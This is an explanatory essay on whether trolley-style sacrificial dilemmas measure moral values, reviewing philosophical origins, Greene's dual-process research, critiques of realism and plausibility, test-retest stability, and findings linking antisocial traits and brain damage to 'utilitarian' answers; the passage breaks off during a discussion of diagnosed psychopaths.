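# Do Trolley-Style Sacrificial Dilemmas Measure Moral Values?

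## What are sacrificial dilemmas, and what are they taken to measure?

A sacrificial dilemma is a short hypothetical story in which harming one person, or a few, is the only way to save a larger number. The best-known examples involve a runaway trolley. Philosophers invented these in the 1960s and 1970s, and psychologists later made them a standard laboratory tool. AI researchers have since used similar stories to collect data on human values from the public and to test language models.

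Researchers usually call accepting the sacrifice the "utilitarian" answer and refusing it the "deontological" one, terms taken from moral philosophy. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is whichever produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Deontological theories give weight to rules, rights and duties that can forbid an act even when it would have the best results. The labels are in quotation marks because someone who gives a "utilitarian" answer may or may not hold anything like utilitarian values.

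### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five people, but the decision-maker is on a bridge over the track and can save them only by pushing a large stranger off it. The stranger's body will stop the trolley, and the stranger will die. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

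Trolley-style dilemmas began with a paper about abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Catholic writers in the abortion debate used the principle that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at, whether as an end or as a means. Foot tested this principle by comparing two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot expected readers to say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one workman, and to be appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man.

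The doctrine of double effect explains the contrast fairly well. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would have no reason to kill the workman if he survived. But Foot came to prefer another explanation, that duties to avoid injuring people ("negative" duties) are generally stricter than duties to help them ("positive" duties). The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, while the judge would have to injure one person to help others.

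Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher at MIT, found a problem with Foot's ranking of duties. The course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote the 1976 paper in which she named the trolley problem. In one of its cases, the driver has died of shock and a passenger called Frank can turn the trolley. If Frank does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's ranking seems to forbid him to turn it. Yet Thomson thought that anyone who would let the driver turn the trolley would let Frank do it too. The push case dates from the same paper. Reading questions from MIT OpenCourseWare quote her comparison between shoving a fat man into the trolley's path and cutting up a healthy person for his organs.

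Nine years later, Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the passenger with a bystander at a switch and worked through the candidate principles. She argued that using a person as a mere means does not explain why pushing is wrong. Her counterexample was a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one man on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. Turning the trolley then uses him as much as pushing would, but she still judged it permissible. She proposed instead that the bystander may turn the trolley because this shifts an existing threat from more people to fewer, by means that do not in themselves violate anybody's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas hitting a switch wrongs no one if the trolley somehow misses the man on the track.

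Foot and Thomson take the verdicts as fixed and use them to test principles. Thomson reports that "everybody to whom I have put this hypothetical case" agrees about the trolley driver, and in a footnote she names one philosopher she thought might disagree, John Taurek, who might have preferred to flip a coin. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an exchange between a psychologist and a philosopher, Conway and Kahane differ over what psychologists can do with such cases. But Kahane is convincing about their origin in philosophy, where a thought experiment of this kind should be easy to answer and the hard part is finding a principle that fits the answers. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, adds that the trolley cases arose as a puzzle within deontological ethics, among philosophers who already took utilitarianism to be false.

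So neither Foot nor Thomson was sorting readers by moral outlook. Cases of this kind make good thought experiments because everybody answers them the same way, but that also makes them poor tests of how readers differ.

### How the answers got their labels

Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, asked why nearly everyone distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case when hardly anyone can justify the distinction. They hypothesized that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this reaction drives the judgment.

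Greene and colleagues assembled 60 dilemmas, including some non-moral ones, such as whether to take the bus or the train. Two coders classified the moral dilemmas as "personal" or "impersonal". A dilemma was personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm, the harm fell on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Versions of the footbridge case, the organ transplant case and a case about throwing people off a sinking lifeboat were personal. The switch case and a case about keeping the money from a lost wallet were impersonal. Nine undergraduates in each of two experiments read the dilemmas in a brain scanner and pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

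Participants showed more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory, when they considered personal dilemmas. The second experiment also measured reaction times. Participants took longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate" on personal dilemmas, but there was no significant difference on the other dilemmas. Greene and colleagues interpreted the delay as a sign that people were answering against their own emotional reaction. Unusual answers might also just take longer, so they added cases to rule out that explanation. In one, a parent must smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing the whole group. Most participants approved of this, but they were still slow to answer.

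Eighteen students is a small sample, and the dilemmas were a mixed set. Kahane points out that one of the personal dilemmas asked about murdering an annoying architect, which neither utilitarians nor their opponents would recommend. A strong emotional reaction to that dilemma is not evidence about deontology. Still, the design suited the question, which was about differences between dilemmas, not between people. Neither button had the word "utilitarian" on it, and Greene and colleagues described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

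The label "utilitarian" came soon afterwards, when *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) described difficult dilemmas in which "utilitarian values" require a personal violation. Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) then gave a definition, using "consequentialist", the name for the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A judgment is consequentialist if it favours a characteristically consequentialist conclusion, such as "better to save more lives", and deontological if it favours a characteristically deontological one. The judge's own moral theory makes little difference on this definition. Greene's example is Thomson, a deontologist who gives a consequentialist answer when she says that the trolley may be turned.

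Used that way, the label describes only the answer, not the person who gives it. But Greene also argued that the two kinds of answer come from different psychological processes, and that the philosophical theories grew out of those processes. On this view, deontological philosophy is largely an attempt to rationalise emotional reactions. This claim goes well beyond the definition, and the two are easy to confuse.

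In Greene's dual-process theory, a quick, automatic emotional reaction against harming someone pushes people to reject the sacrifice, while slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits pushes them to accept it. The two processes run in parallel, and a person's answer depends on which is stronger in that case.

A fair amount of evidence supports some version of this. In their handbook chapter *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe an experiment in which a distracting mental task slowed people down when they accepted the sacrifice but not when they refused it, though they also point to critics of the brain-imaging results. In the exchange with Kahane, Conway reports that people with more empathic concern tend to refuse the sacrifice and people who do well on tests of reflective thinking tend to accept it, but concedes that the evidence is a bit mixed.

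It is less clear what the "reasoning" consists of, since nobody needs to think hard to see that five is more than one. Kahane, replying to Conway, suggests that the effort may only be that of overriding a strong intuition, which a selfish person might also need to walk away from a train wreck without helping. In any case, the theory implies a problem with using the answers as a test, because a "utilitarian" answer can come from a great deal of deliberation or from a weak emotional reaction, and two people who give it may have very little in common.

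### The conventional score

Trolley research grew quickly. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted at least 136 behavioural-science papers since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, including 65 that reported original studies using them as stimuli. The conventional score for a person's answers is the share of dilemmas in which that person accepts the sacrifice. Here is an invented example with ten dilemmas and two respondents.

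| Proposed act | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit the switch; one dies, five live | Yes | Yes |
| Turn the trolley onto the looping track | Yes | Yes |
| Divert lethal fumes from a room of five to a room of one | Yes | Yes |
| Smother a crying baby to save the group | Yes | Yes |
| Give a vaccine that harms a few and saves many more | Yes | No |
| Have a self-driving car swerve into one pedestrian to miss several | Yes | No |
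| Throw someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest | No | Yes |
| Push the stranger off the footbridge | No | Yes |
| Cut up one healthy person for organs to save five | No | No |
| Make a gas that cures five patients and poisons a sixth | No | No |

Ana and Ben each accept six of the ten sacrifices, so both score 0.6, even though their answers follow different patterns. Ana will redirect a threat but mostly will not lay hands on anyone. Ben will push a man off a bridge, and may refuse other sacrifices simply because he distrusts vaccines and self-driving cars.

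In all ten dilemmas, the action saves more people than it harms, so reluctance to cause harm and concern for the outcome always favor opposite answers. The score reflects only which of the two was stronger, so someone who feels both strongly and someone who hardly feels either can both score 0.6.

Many later studies use only "high-conflict" dilemmas, meaning those on which people disagree. This makes sense for a test that has to distinguish between people. But, as Kahane notes, it excludes the organ-transplant case because almost everyone refuses to sacrifice the one person, even though utilitarian and deontological principles clearly conflict there.

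### From an answer to a value

A score of 0.6 summarizes a person's answers to ten stories. Treating it as a measure of their moral values requires further inference. Suppose Maria says the push is acceptable.

1. **Answer:** Maria says that pushing the stranger is acceptable.
2. **Disposition:** she would say so again next month, and would say similar things about other cases in which harming a few saves many.
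3. **Value:** she has this disposition because she gives everyone's welfare equal weight and wants as much of it as possible.
4. **Conduct:** she would act on that value when real people stand to suffer or benefit.

Psychologists have separate standards for the steps in this inference. *Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated, on another day or with other items of the same kind. It bears on the step from answer to disposition, and Conway cites work by Helzer and colleagues (2017) arguing that people are reasonably consistent in these judgments. *External validity* is the degree to which a study's results hold in other situations. It bears on how far the disposition extends, since Maria might be consistent about trolleys but judge differently about hospital beds. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure,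 and it bears on the step from disposition to value. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which answers forecast later behaviour, and it bears on the step to conduct.

A test can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, schoolchildren's shoe sizes are highly reliable and predict how well the children read, but they don't measure reading ability. They predict it because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

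Most of the argument about sacrificial dilemmas concerns their construct validity. One piece of evidence in their favour comes from Conway, who describes data from 273 people with graduate degrees. Philosophers in the sample who identified as consequentialists endorsed sacrificial harm more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. But this shows only that consequentialist philosophers tend to accept the sacrifice. For the dilemmas to be a valid measure, people who accept the sacrifice must also tend to be utilitarians.

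Willingness to push the stranger can be weak evidence that someone is a utilitarian. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 5% of people are utilitarians, that all of them would push, and that 30% of everyone else would too. Then 33.5% of people would push, and only about 15% of those (5 out of 33.5) would be utilitarians. Willingness to hit the switch is even weaker evidence. If all utilitarians and 85% of everyone else would hit it, about 6% of those who would hit it are utilitarians, compared with 5% of people overall.

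Researchers disagree about what sacrificial dilemmas can show. Bauman and colleagues are seriously concerned that the dilemmas are too unrealistic to tell us much about moral judgment elsewhere, though they would keep them as one source of data among several. Kahane holds that the dilemmas capture at most a narrow attitude to harm, because rejecting one rule against harming people falls far short of the impartial concern for everyone that defines utilitarianism. Conway holds that they reveal the psychological processes behind moral decisions rather than the principles people hold. Conway also defends something close to the most favourable view, that the dilemmas are adequate models of real trade-offs, and gives the example of an administrator in a hospital overwhelmed by COVID who must decide which patients to sacrifice so that others live.

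## Do people take the scenarios seriously?

Maria, who says that pushing the stranger is acceptable, may have imagined a man dying under a trolley, or she may have imagined something closer to a cartoon. If it was a cartoon, her answer says little about what she thinks of killing people. Bauman and colleagues suspect that many trolley answers are like that. They split the worry into three, using a distinction from social psychology:

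- *Experimental realism*: the situation engages participants, and they take the study seriously.
- *Mundane realism*: the events in the study resemble events in participants' everyday lives.
- *Psychological realism*: the same mental processes are at work in the study as in comparable situations outside it.

A scenario can have one kind of realism without another. A flight simulator, for example, is nothing like most people's daily lives, but it can still make them sweat. Bauman and colleagues argue that trolley problems do badly on all three kinds of realism, and they ran a small study on each.

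### Laughing at the footbridge

Trolley cases have contained jokes from the start. Foot remarks that if the lone workman somehow escaped, her tram driver would not "then leap off and brain him with a crowbar". Jokes that are harmless in a philosophy article might do harm in an experiment. Research on humour suggests that people laugh at wrongdoing when it seems harmless or impossible, so someone who laughs at a death in a story may have stopped treating it as a death. Bauman and colleagues say that their students laugh at the footbridge case but are noticeably less comfortable discussing child labour or waterboarding.

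They gave 84 psychology undergraduates either the switch case or the footbridge case. The students rated how wrong the act was, and then whether the story was funny, whether it was amusing and whether it made them laugh, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 5 ("a lot"). Of those who read the footbridge case, 63% found at least a little humour in it, compared with 33% of those who read the switch case.

People find the footbridge case only mildly funny. Its average humour rating was 2.1, compared with 1.0 for the switch case, where 1 means "a little". The footbridge group also condemned the act more, rating the push 3.3 for wrongness, while the switch group rated pulling the switch 1.4. If amusement simply turned off moral concern, the footbridge group should have condemned the act less. Amusement might still reduce concern somewhat, since we don't know how harshly the same students would have judged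 a footbridge case without the comedy. The study compares only the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the students who laughed were the ones who approved of pushing.

Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, asked about seriousness more directly. They wrote 38 dilemmas based on real events, such as a 2007 decision in France about whether to loosen the criterion of death for organ donors, and compared them with standard dilemmas. They tested 545 German-speaking participants, mostly students, in a laboratory and 244 Americans online. The Americans rated the statement "It was easy to take the scenario and the moral decision seriously" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.47 for the historical dilemmas, 5.02 for the standard ones and 4.67 for the footbridge dilemma.

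All of these are above the midpoint, which counts against the idea that most people treat the footbridge dilemma as a joke. But people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that the study is silly, and some of the Americans may not have been reading closely, since 9% of them, but none of the Germans, said they remembered both the real incident behind a dilemma about a rope ladder and how it ended. The German data also include time spent, which doesn't depend on self-report. Participants spent about 10% longer per word on the historical dilemmas, which suggests somewhat more engagement, though not a different kind of activity.

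### Unlike anything in everyday life

Students often challenge the footbridge story by doubting that a man's body could stop a trolley, asking why the workers can't step aside, or asking whether the law would punish them for pushing him. To measure how unrealistic people find such cases, Bauman and colleagues asked 223 online participants to read five scenarios and rate each on four statements, such as "This scenario is similar to choices people make in real life". One scenario was the Heinz dilemma, which dominated moral psychology before trolley problems did. In it, a man must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that might save his dying wife.

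| Scenario | Average realism (1–7) |
| --- | --- |
| Footbridge | 3.5 |
| Switch | 3.9 |
| Heinz dilemma | 4.8 |
| Gay marriage | 6.4 |
| Abortion | 6.5 |

The bottom two rows are not a fair comparison with the footbridge. They concern whether a couple should be able to marry and whether a 19-year-old should be able to end a pregnancy. Participants would obviously recognise both as situations that happen, and neither involves killing one person to save several. Bauman and colleagues use them only as reference points, not as proposed replacements. The Heinz dilemma is a better comparison because it is also an invented story about breaking a rule to save a life, and it scores more than a point higher than the footbridge.

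Their data also cover only two trolley cases, and they extend the conclusion to other sacrificial dilemmas by analogy. That step is hasty, because ratings differ widely between dilemmas. On a similar seven-point measure, Körner and Deutsch's German participants gave the footbridge 3.08, the lowest rating of the 15 standard dilemmas in that study. They gave the crying baby 4.68 and the lifeboat 4.61, not far below the historical dilemmas' average of 5.03. The objection therefore applies less to a conventional score based on lifeboats and crying babies than to one based on footbridges.

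The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that a lack of mundane realism often doesn't matter. An experimenter may want to test a theory by finding out whether something it predicts *can* happen. If it does happen in an artificial setting, the theory gains support, and the theory, not the setting, is what applies to the outside world. Greene's original brain-scanning experiment fits this description fairly well, since it needed only contrasting cases, however odd.

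Kahane sees an advantage in far-fetched cases because they separate considerations that are mixed together in real ones, and they can elicit judgments that don't merely repeat social convention. A doctor allocating a ventilator must think about the law, professional duties and uncertain prognoses as well as the number of lives. A trolley story removes most of these complications. Kahane adds that his own objections to the dilemmas would apply even if the cases were highly realistic.

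This seems right, and Bauman and colleagues partly agree, since they call mundane realism desirable but say it may not be necessary in every study. But Mook's defence works best when a study is testing a theory of moral judgment. The setting matters more when someone uses the dilemmas to find out how utilitarian Maria is, because they want to know about her attitudes outside the experiment.

### Discomfort with people who disagree

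Even Mook thought that an experiment must engage the mental process it is about. Bauman and colleagues illustrate this with fruit flies, which are useful for studying human genetics because their DNA works much as ours does, but not for studying human bones, because they have none. It would be tolerable that people laugh at the trolley scenarios and that the scenarios are implausible if people judged these cases the way they judge other moral questions. If they don't, the results may not apply to those other questions at all. Psychological realism is therefore the most important of the three kinds of realism, and the study that tests it is the most important of the studies.

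One test of whether people take the scenarios seriously is how they feel about those who disagree with them. People with strong moral convictions are usually somewhat reluctant to associate with the other side. Someone who regards child labour as a grave wrong, for example, would probably not want a close friend who defends it. But in Bauman and colleagues' classes, nobody shuns the student who would push the man, and the other students are mostly curious.

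Forty-eight online participants judged both trolley cases and said how far each choice reflected their core moral values. They then rated how comfortable they would be with someone of the opposite opinion in each of ten roles, including roommate, doctor and president of the United States. Finally, they rated the scenario's realism. Overall, stronger moral conviction did not significantly predict greater discomfort with dissenters in either case. It did so only at high levels of perceived realism, meaning one standard deviation above the average, a score higher than about five in six people would give.

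If this is correct, most people can call the push "wrong" without the reaction that usually accompanies that judgment. It would also mean that the trade-off between one life and five isn't what prevents the reaction, since people who believe the story do have it. Bauman and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the structure of the dilemmas but change the settings, for example to product safety, layoffs or the allocation of scarce medical resources.

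A study of 48 people is far too small to establish that conviction and discomfort are unrelated at average realism. It would miss a true correlation of 0.25 about six times in ten, and the estimates did point in the expected direction, so a real link could easily have gone undetected. The crucial test, whether the effect of conviction depends on realism, only just reached significance in the switch case (p = 0.049) but was much clearer in the footbridge case (p = 0.003).

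Two of the five items in the realism score asked whether the scenario was funny or humorous, so the score doesn't separate people who found the story believable from people who just didn't find it funny. Participants also rated realism last, so some might have called the scenario realistic because they already felt strongly. The study raises a good question, and someone should repeat it with several hundred people.

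### Doubting that the push would work

The story says the stranger's body will stop the trolley, but a reader may doubt this and answer a different question from the one asked.

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, asked them to suspend disbelief, and gave each of them one version of the footbridge case. They excluded the 31 people, out of 664, who said they had been unable or unwilling to go along with the story. The rest estimated how likely the act was, in reality, to turn out as described, better or worse. Even among these people, those who thought it likely to turn out worse rated it as less morally acceptable. A second experiment also found that expectations were related to answers.

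Greene and colleagues call this tendency "unconscious realism" but note that people might decide that pushing is wrong and only then tell themselves that it wouldn't work. They also adjusted for expectations and still found their main result, which was that people judged it worse to shove the man with a pole than to drop him through a trapdoor by pressing a switch beside him. So disbelief doesn't invalidate every comparison between dilemmas.

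Disbelief in the scenario is a bigger problem for comparisons between people, because whether pushing the man seems likely to save lives depends on how likely a person thinks it is to work. Let *p* be the chance that the man's body would stop the trolley, and suppose that the five will certainly die if it doesn't stop. The man dies whether or not the push works, so the expected number of deaths from pushing is 1 + 5(1 − *p*). If nobody pushes him, it is 5. Pushing therefore reduces expected deaths only if *p* is greater than 1/5.

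With the switch, by contrast, one person dies if it works, and if it fails, the five die as they would have anyway. If *p* is the probability that it works, the expected number of deaths is *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*, which is below 5 for any chance of success. A strict utilitarian who thinks a human body has a one in ten chance of stopping a trolley should therefore hit the switch but refuse to push. Her answers would match those of someone who thinks it wrong to use a person to stop a trolley, and conventional scoring would classify her refusal as "deontological".

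Experimental evidence indicates that plausibility affects answers. Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each dilemma, keeping the act and its stated consequences the same. Across two experiments, 417 participants gave more "deontological" answers to the implausible versions. This avoids the problem with Greene and colleagues' correlation, because the experimenters set the plausibility themselves. Körner and colleagues suggest that participants may be weighing harms and benefits by what they believe would really happen, or may be objecting to a story that allows only two options.

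Körner and Deutsch had participants rate, from 1 to 7, how plausible each dilemma was (whether the act would have the stated results and whether there was really no better option) and how appropriate the act was.

| Dilemma | Plausible (Germany) | Appropriate (Germany) | Plausible (US) | Appropriate (US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 3.95 | 4.01 | 4.91 | 4.34 |
| Footbridge | 2.59 | 2.26 | 4.44 | 3.55 |
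| Lifeboat | 4.22 | 3.92 | 5.07 | 4.64 |
| Crying baby | 4.05 | 3.36 | 4.81 | 3.93 |
| Organ transplant | 3.81 | 1.55 | 4.64 | 3.04 |

Across all of Körner and Deutsch's dilemmas, old and new, plausibility and appropriateness correlated at 0.49 in the German sample and 0.63 in the American one. This shows that people approve more of acts they think would work, whether those acts are utilitarian or follow a moral rule. Körner and Deutsch describe the correlation as realism going with more "utilitarian" judgments, but in 12 of the 38 historical dilemmas the proposed act is the one that a moral rule supports, such as paying a ransom to save hostages.

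Both samples found the transplant case more plausible than the footbridge case, but approved of it less. Doubt about whether transplants work doesn't explain why people refuse to cut up a healthy person for organs. So doubts about the mechanics probably explain some of the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge, but far from all of it.

### Adding detail to the story

If thin, implausible stories are the problem, fuller ones might fix it. The most dramatic result of this kind comes from Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), who argued in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* that the usual text is lopsided because it says what happens if you act but doesn't spell out what happens if you don't. Each of 299 online participants read one dilemma. Some got the usual text and the usual yes-or-no question about whether the act was appropriate. Others got an expanded text, which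 added that if nobody acted, the lone workman would live and the five would die.

Of the 160 people who read the usual text, 43 (27%) chose to save the five, compared with 116 of the 139 (83%) who read the expanded text. Among people whose dilemma involved pushing someone, the share was about 10% with the usual text and about 77% with the expanded text.

The extra sentences probably didn't do all of this, since anyone who reads the usual version can work out that the five will die if no one intervenes. Kusev and colleagues also changed the question. Readers of the expanded text had to choose between "Sacrifice one workman in order to save five workmen" and "Sacrifice five workmen in order to save one workman". The second option describes leaving the trolley alone as a sacrifice of five people. For someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die, that wording removes the distinction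 that matters and leaves no way to say that pushing is wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of the added information from the effect of the new question, but it does show that a person's apparent "utilitarianism" can depend heavily on how the researcher asks.

A later experiment made a smaller change to the task. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) reports on 334 French psychology students who answered questions about three dilemmas, including the footbridge. Half read the full story first, and the other half saw only the questions, which mentioned the push, the trolley and the five workmen. All the students said how appropriate the act was and whether they would do it.

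Reading the story made students more willing to say they would act, by about half a point on a six-point scale, but it didn't change how appropriate they thought the act was or how realistic they found the dilemma. The story stated that the act was the only way to save the five and that it would succeed, and students who read it found the act somewhat more plausible. But in the statistical model, this plausibility accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.50-point difference, leaving most of the effect unexplained.

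A familiar setting seems to matter less than one might expect. The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers replace trolleys with a decision that was in the news, about which patients should get scarce equipment. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, describe an earlier study by Kneer and Hannikainen in which people accepted a sacrifice more readily in a COVID ward than at a house fire. They point out that the two stories differ in much more than realism, because one involves disconnecting a patient's oxygen and the other involves calling off firefighters.

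Carron and colleagues wrote two versions of a single dilemma, one set in the pandemic and one not, and gave them to French participants in January 2021. They expected the pandemic version to produce more "utilitarian" answers, but it didn't. In a second experiment, the setting again made no difference, but participants were more willing to choose the sacrifice when the story made it plausible that the act would work.

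Virtual reality makes the scene more vivid but no more likely. Carron and colleagues' review of virtual reality studies describes one in which 90% of participants turned a virtual trolley, much as people say they would in written surveys. It also describes several later studies in which people were more willing to sacrifice someone in virtual reality than on paper. They could be treating the virtual version as a video game rather than taking it more seriously.

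These experiments suggest that the setting matters less than whether readers believe the act would work. Moving the dilemma from a trolley track to a hospital won't help much if readers still think of a better option.

### Stable answers to familiar stories

Many participants have seen trolley problems before. Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology undergraduates whether they recognised the cases. Their courses had not covered trolley problems, but 64% recognised the switch case and 39% recognised the footbridge case. Among 84 marketing students, the figures were 64% and 52%. Bauman and colleagues also cite a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where many psychologists recruit participants. About 30% of these workers knew the switch case, as did 85% of the most active 1%.

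This familiarity weakens the argument that strange cases are useful because nobody arrives with a rehearsed answer. A participant who has already argued about the footbridge case may be repeating the position they took then. Familiarity has probably grown since 2014, because so many trolley studies and press articles about them have been published.

People's answers to the dilemmas are fairly stable from one week to the next, which would be unlikely if they were just jokes or guesses. When people answer the same set twice, about a week apart, their two sets of answers correlate at about 0.66, which is respectable for a questionnaire (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared dilemma answers with answers to two standard moral questionnaires and found them about equally stable.

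Answers to single dilemmas are less stable. On any one dilemma, about one person in seven switches sides of the scale within a week. A researcher who classifies people by their answer to the footbridge dilemma alone would misclassify a fair number of them, whereas a score based on many dilemmas averages out some of this variation.

Memory could explain part of the stability over a week, especially with such well-known stories, but it is less likely to explain stability over eight years. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is utilitarian sacrifice becoming more morally permissible?*, retested a panel of participants after that long and found no overall change in how they judged several dilemmas. Because this result is an average, some individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions. But a more recent sample, the same age as the original participants had been,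 was more accepting of the sacrifice. Younger generations seem to answer differently, which would be odd if the answers were only noise.

Responses are also somewhat consistent between countries. Körner and Deutsch's German and American participants both rated hitting the switch as more appropriate than pushing the man, though the gap was less than half as large in the American sample. Two Western samples are a weak test, and the American one may have contained more careless answers, which would shrink the gap.

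So the answers are reliable enough that they must reflect something about the people who give them, but that doesn't make them a valid measure of moral values. Most of the problems above are compatible with stable answers. A reader who thinks that no human body could stop a trolley will refuse to push each time they are asked. If German and American readers share that doubt, they will also rank the switch and footbridge cases in the same order, and both samples did find the footbridge less plausible. A reader who finds the story silly may approve of the killing every time, and so may one who isn't much troubled by the thought of killing someone, whether or not they care about the five.

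## Why do people with antisocial traits give more "utilitarian" answers?

Someone who isn't troubled by the thought of killing has little reason to refuse a sacrifice. In *The Mismeasure of Morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) found that callous and manipulative people give more "utilitarian" answers.

Some psychologists had begun to treat the "utilitarian" answer as correct and refusal as an error, like the errors people make when they rely on rules of thumb. On this view, the as many as 90% of people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge are wrong. In response, Bartels and Pizarro wanted to find out what the minority who would push him are like.

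### A study of 208 students

They paid 208 undergraduates $3 each to answer 14 dilemmas, including the switch, footbridge, organ-transplant and crying-baby cases. Each dilemma asked whether the student would carry out the sacrifice, and the students answered on a graded scale. They also filled in three questionnaires:

- *Psychopathy*: 30 items about low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking, such as "I like to see fist-fights". In students, this measures subclinical psychopathy, meaning callous and manipulative tendencies in people without a diagnosis.
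- *Machiavellianism*: 20 items about cynicism, emotional detachment and manipulating others, for example by telling people what they want to hear.
- *No Meaning*: 18 items about finding life pointless. Bartels and Pizarro reasoned that killing one to save five might be just a "math problem" to someone who sees no meaning in life.

Men scored higher than women on all three traits and accepted more sacrifices. People also differ in how much they want to look good to a researcher, which psychologists call social desirability. The right-hand column adjusts for sex and social desirability.

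| Trait | Correlation with accepting sacrifices | Adjusted (standardised coefficient) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathy | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| No Meaning | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The result holds even for dilemmas that philosophers judged to set utilitarianism against deontology. Kahane and Shackel had asked philosophers in an earlier study which of Greene's dilemmas did this. Seven of the 14 dilemmas passed that test, and on those seven all three traits still predicted acceptance, with correlations of 0.30, 0.19 and 0.21.

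Bartels and Pizarro concluded that answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't show whether people accept the sacrifice out of concern for others or are just less averse to causing someone's death. Someone who likes the idea of killing will approve of pushing the man in the footbridge case, but that answer isn't evidence that utilitarian arguments have persuaded them.

Bartels and Pizarro also warned against using "utilitarian" answers as a standard of good judgment, because the best moral judges would then tend to be people most of us consider less moral. A utilitarian could fairly reply that callous people sometimes give the right answer for bad reasons. Bartels and Pizarro accept that a theory's truth doesn't depend on who finds it attractive, and that emotional detachment might help someone act for the greater good in a rare emergency. So the study gives us little reason to reject utilitarianism,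 but much more reason to doubt that we can infer people's motives from their answers.

### Patients with brain damage

A correlation among students can't show that weak emotion causes people to accept sacrifices. Brain injuries provide better evidence, because they can change a person's emotions in adulthood while leaving reasoning largely intact.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline, that helps to produce emotions such as guilt and compassion. The damage came from a ruptured aneurysm in four of them and from tumour surgery in the other two. Their intelligence was generally normal, but they showed little empathy or guilt, and emotional pictures didn't produce the usual changes in their skin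 conductance, a sign of arousal. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

All three groups answered the impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case, in much the same way. They also agreed on personal dilemmas with an easy answer. For example, every patient refused to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients differed from the other two groups on the 13 high-conflict personal dilemmas, such as smothering a baby to save a group. Their odds of accepting the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

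Brain damage from a ruptured blood vessel is unlikely to have made a patient care more about strangers. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who lack the usual emotional reaction rely on rules they know explicitly, including rules in favour of saving more people and against harming people. This would explain why they still refuse to harm someone for no worthwhile purpose.

Six patients is a small sample, but *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), a review of lesion studies, describes the same pattern in several other studies. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues found that patients with this damage accepted fewer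 sacrifices than healthy people and showed more emotional arousal. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites work by Moretto and colleagues in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to the dilemmas were also less willing to endorse the harm.

### Diagnosed psychopaths

If callousness leads people to accept sacrifices, diagnosed psychopaths should accept a lot of them. The evidence on this conflicts.

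In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 healthy men. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. They concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong as well as anyone but aren't moved by it.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from 14 psychopaths. In 11 of the personal dilemmas, the harm would benefit other people. The psychopathic group was more accepting of the harm than the comparison groups in eight of these, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four. Cima and colleagues point out that answers varied too much for these gaps to be statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

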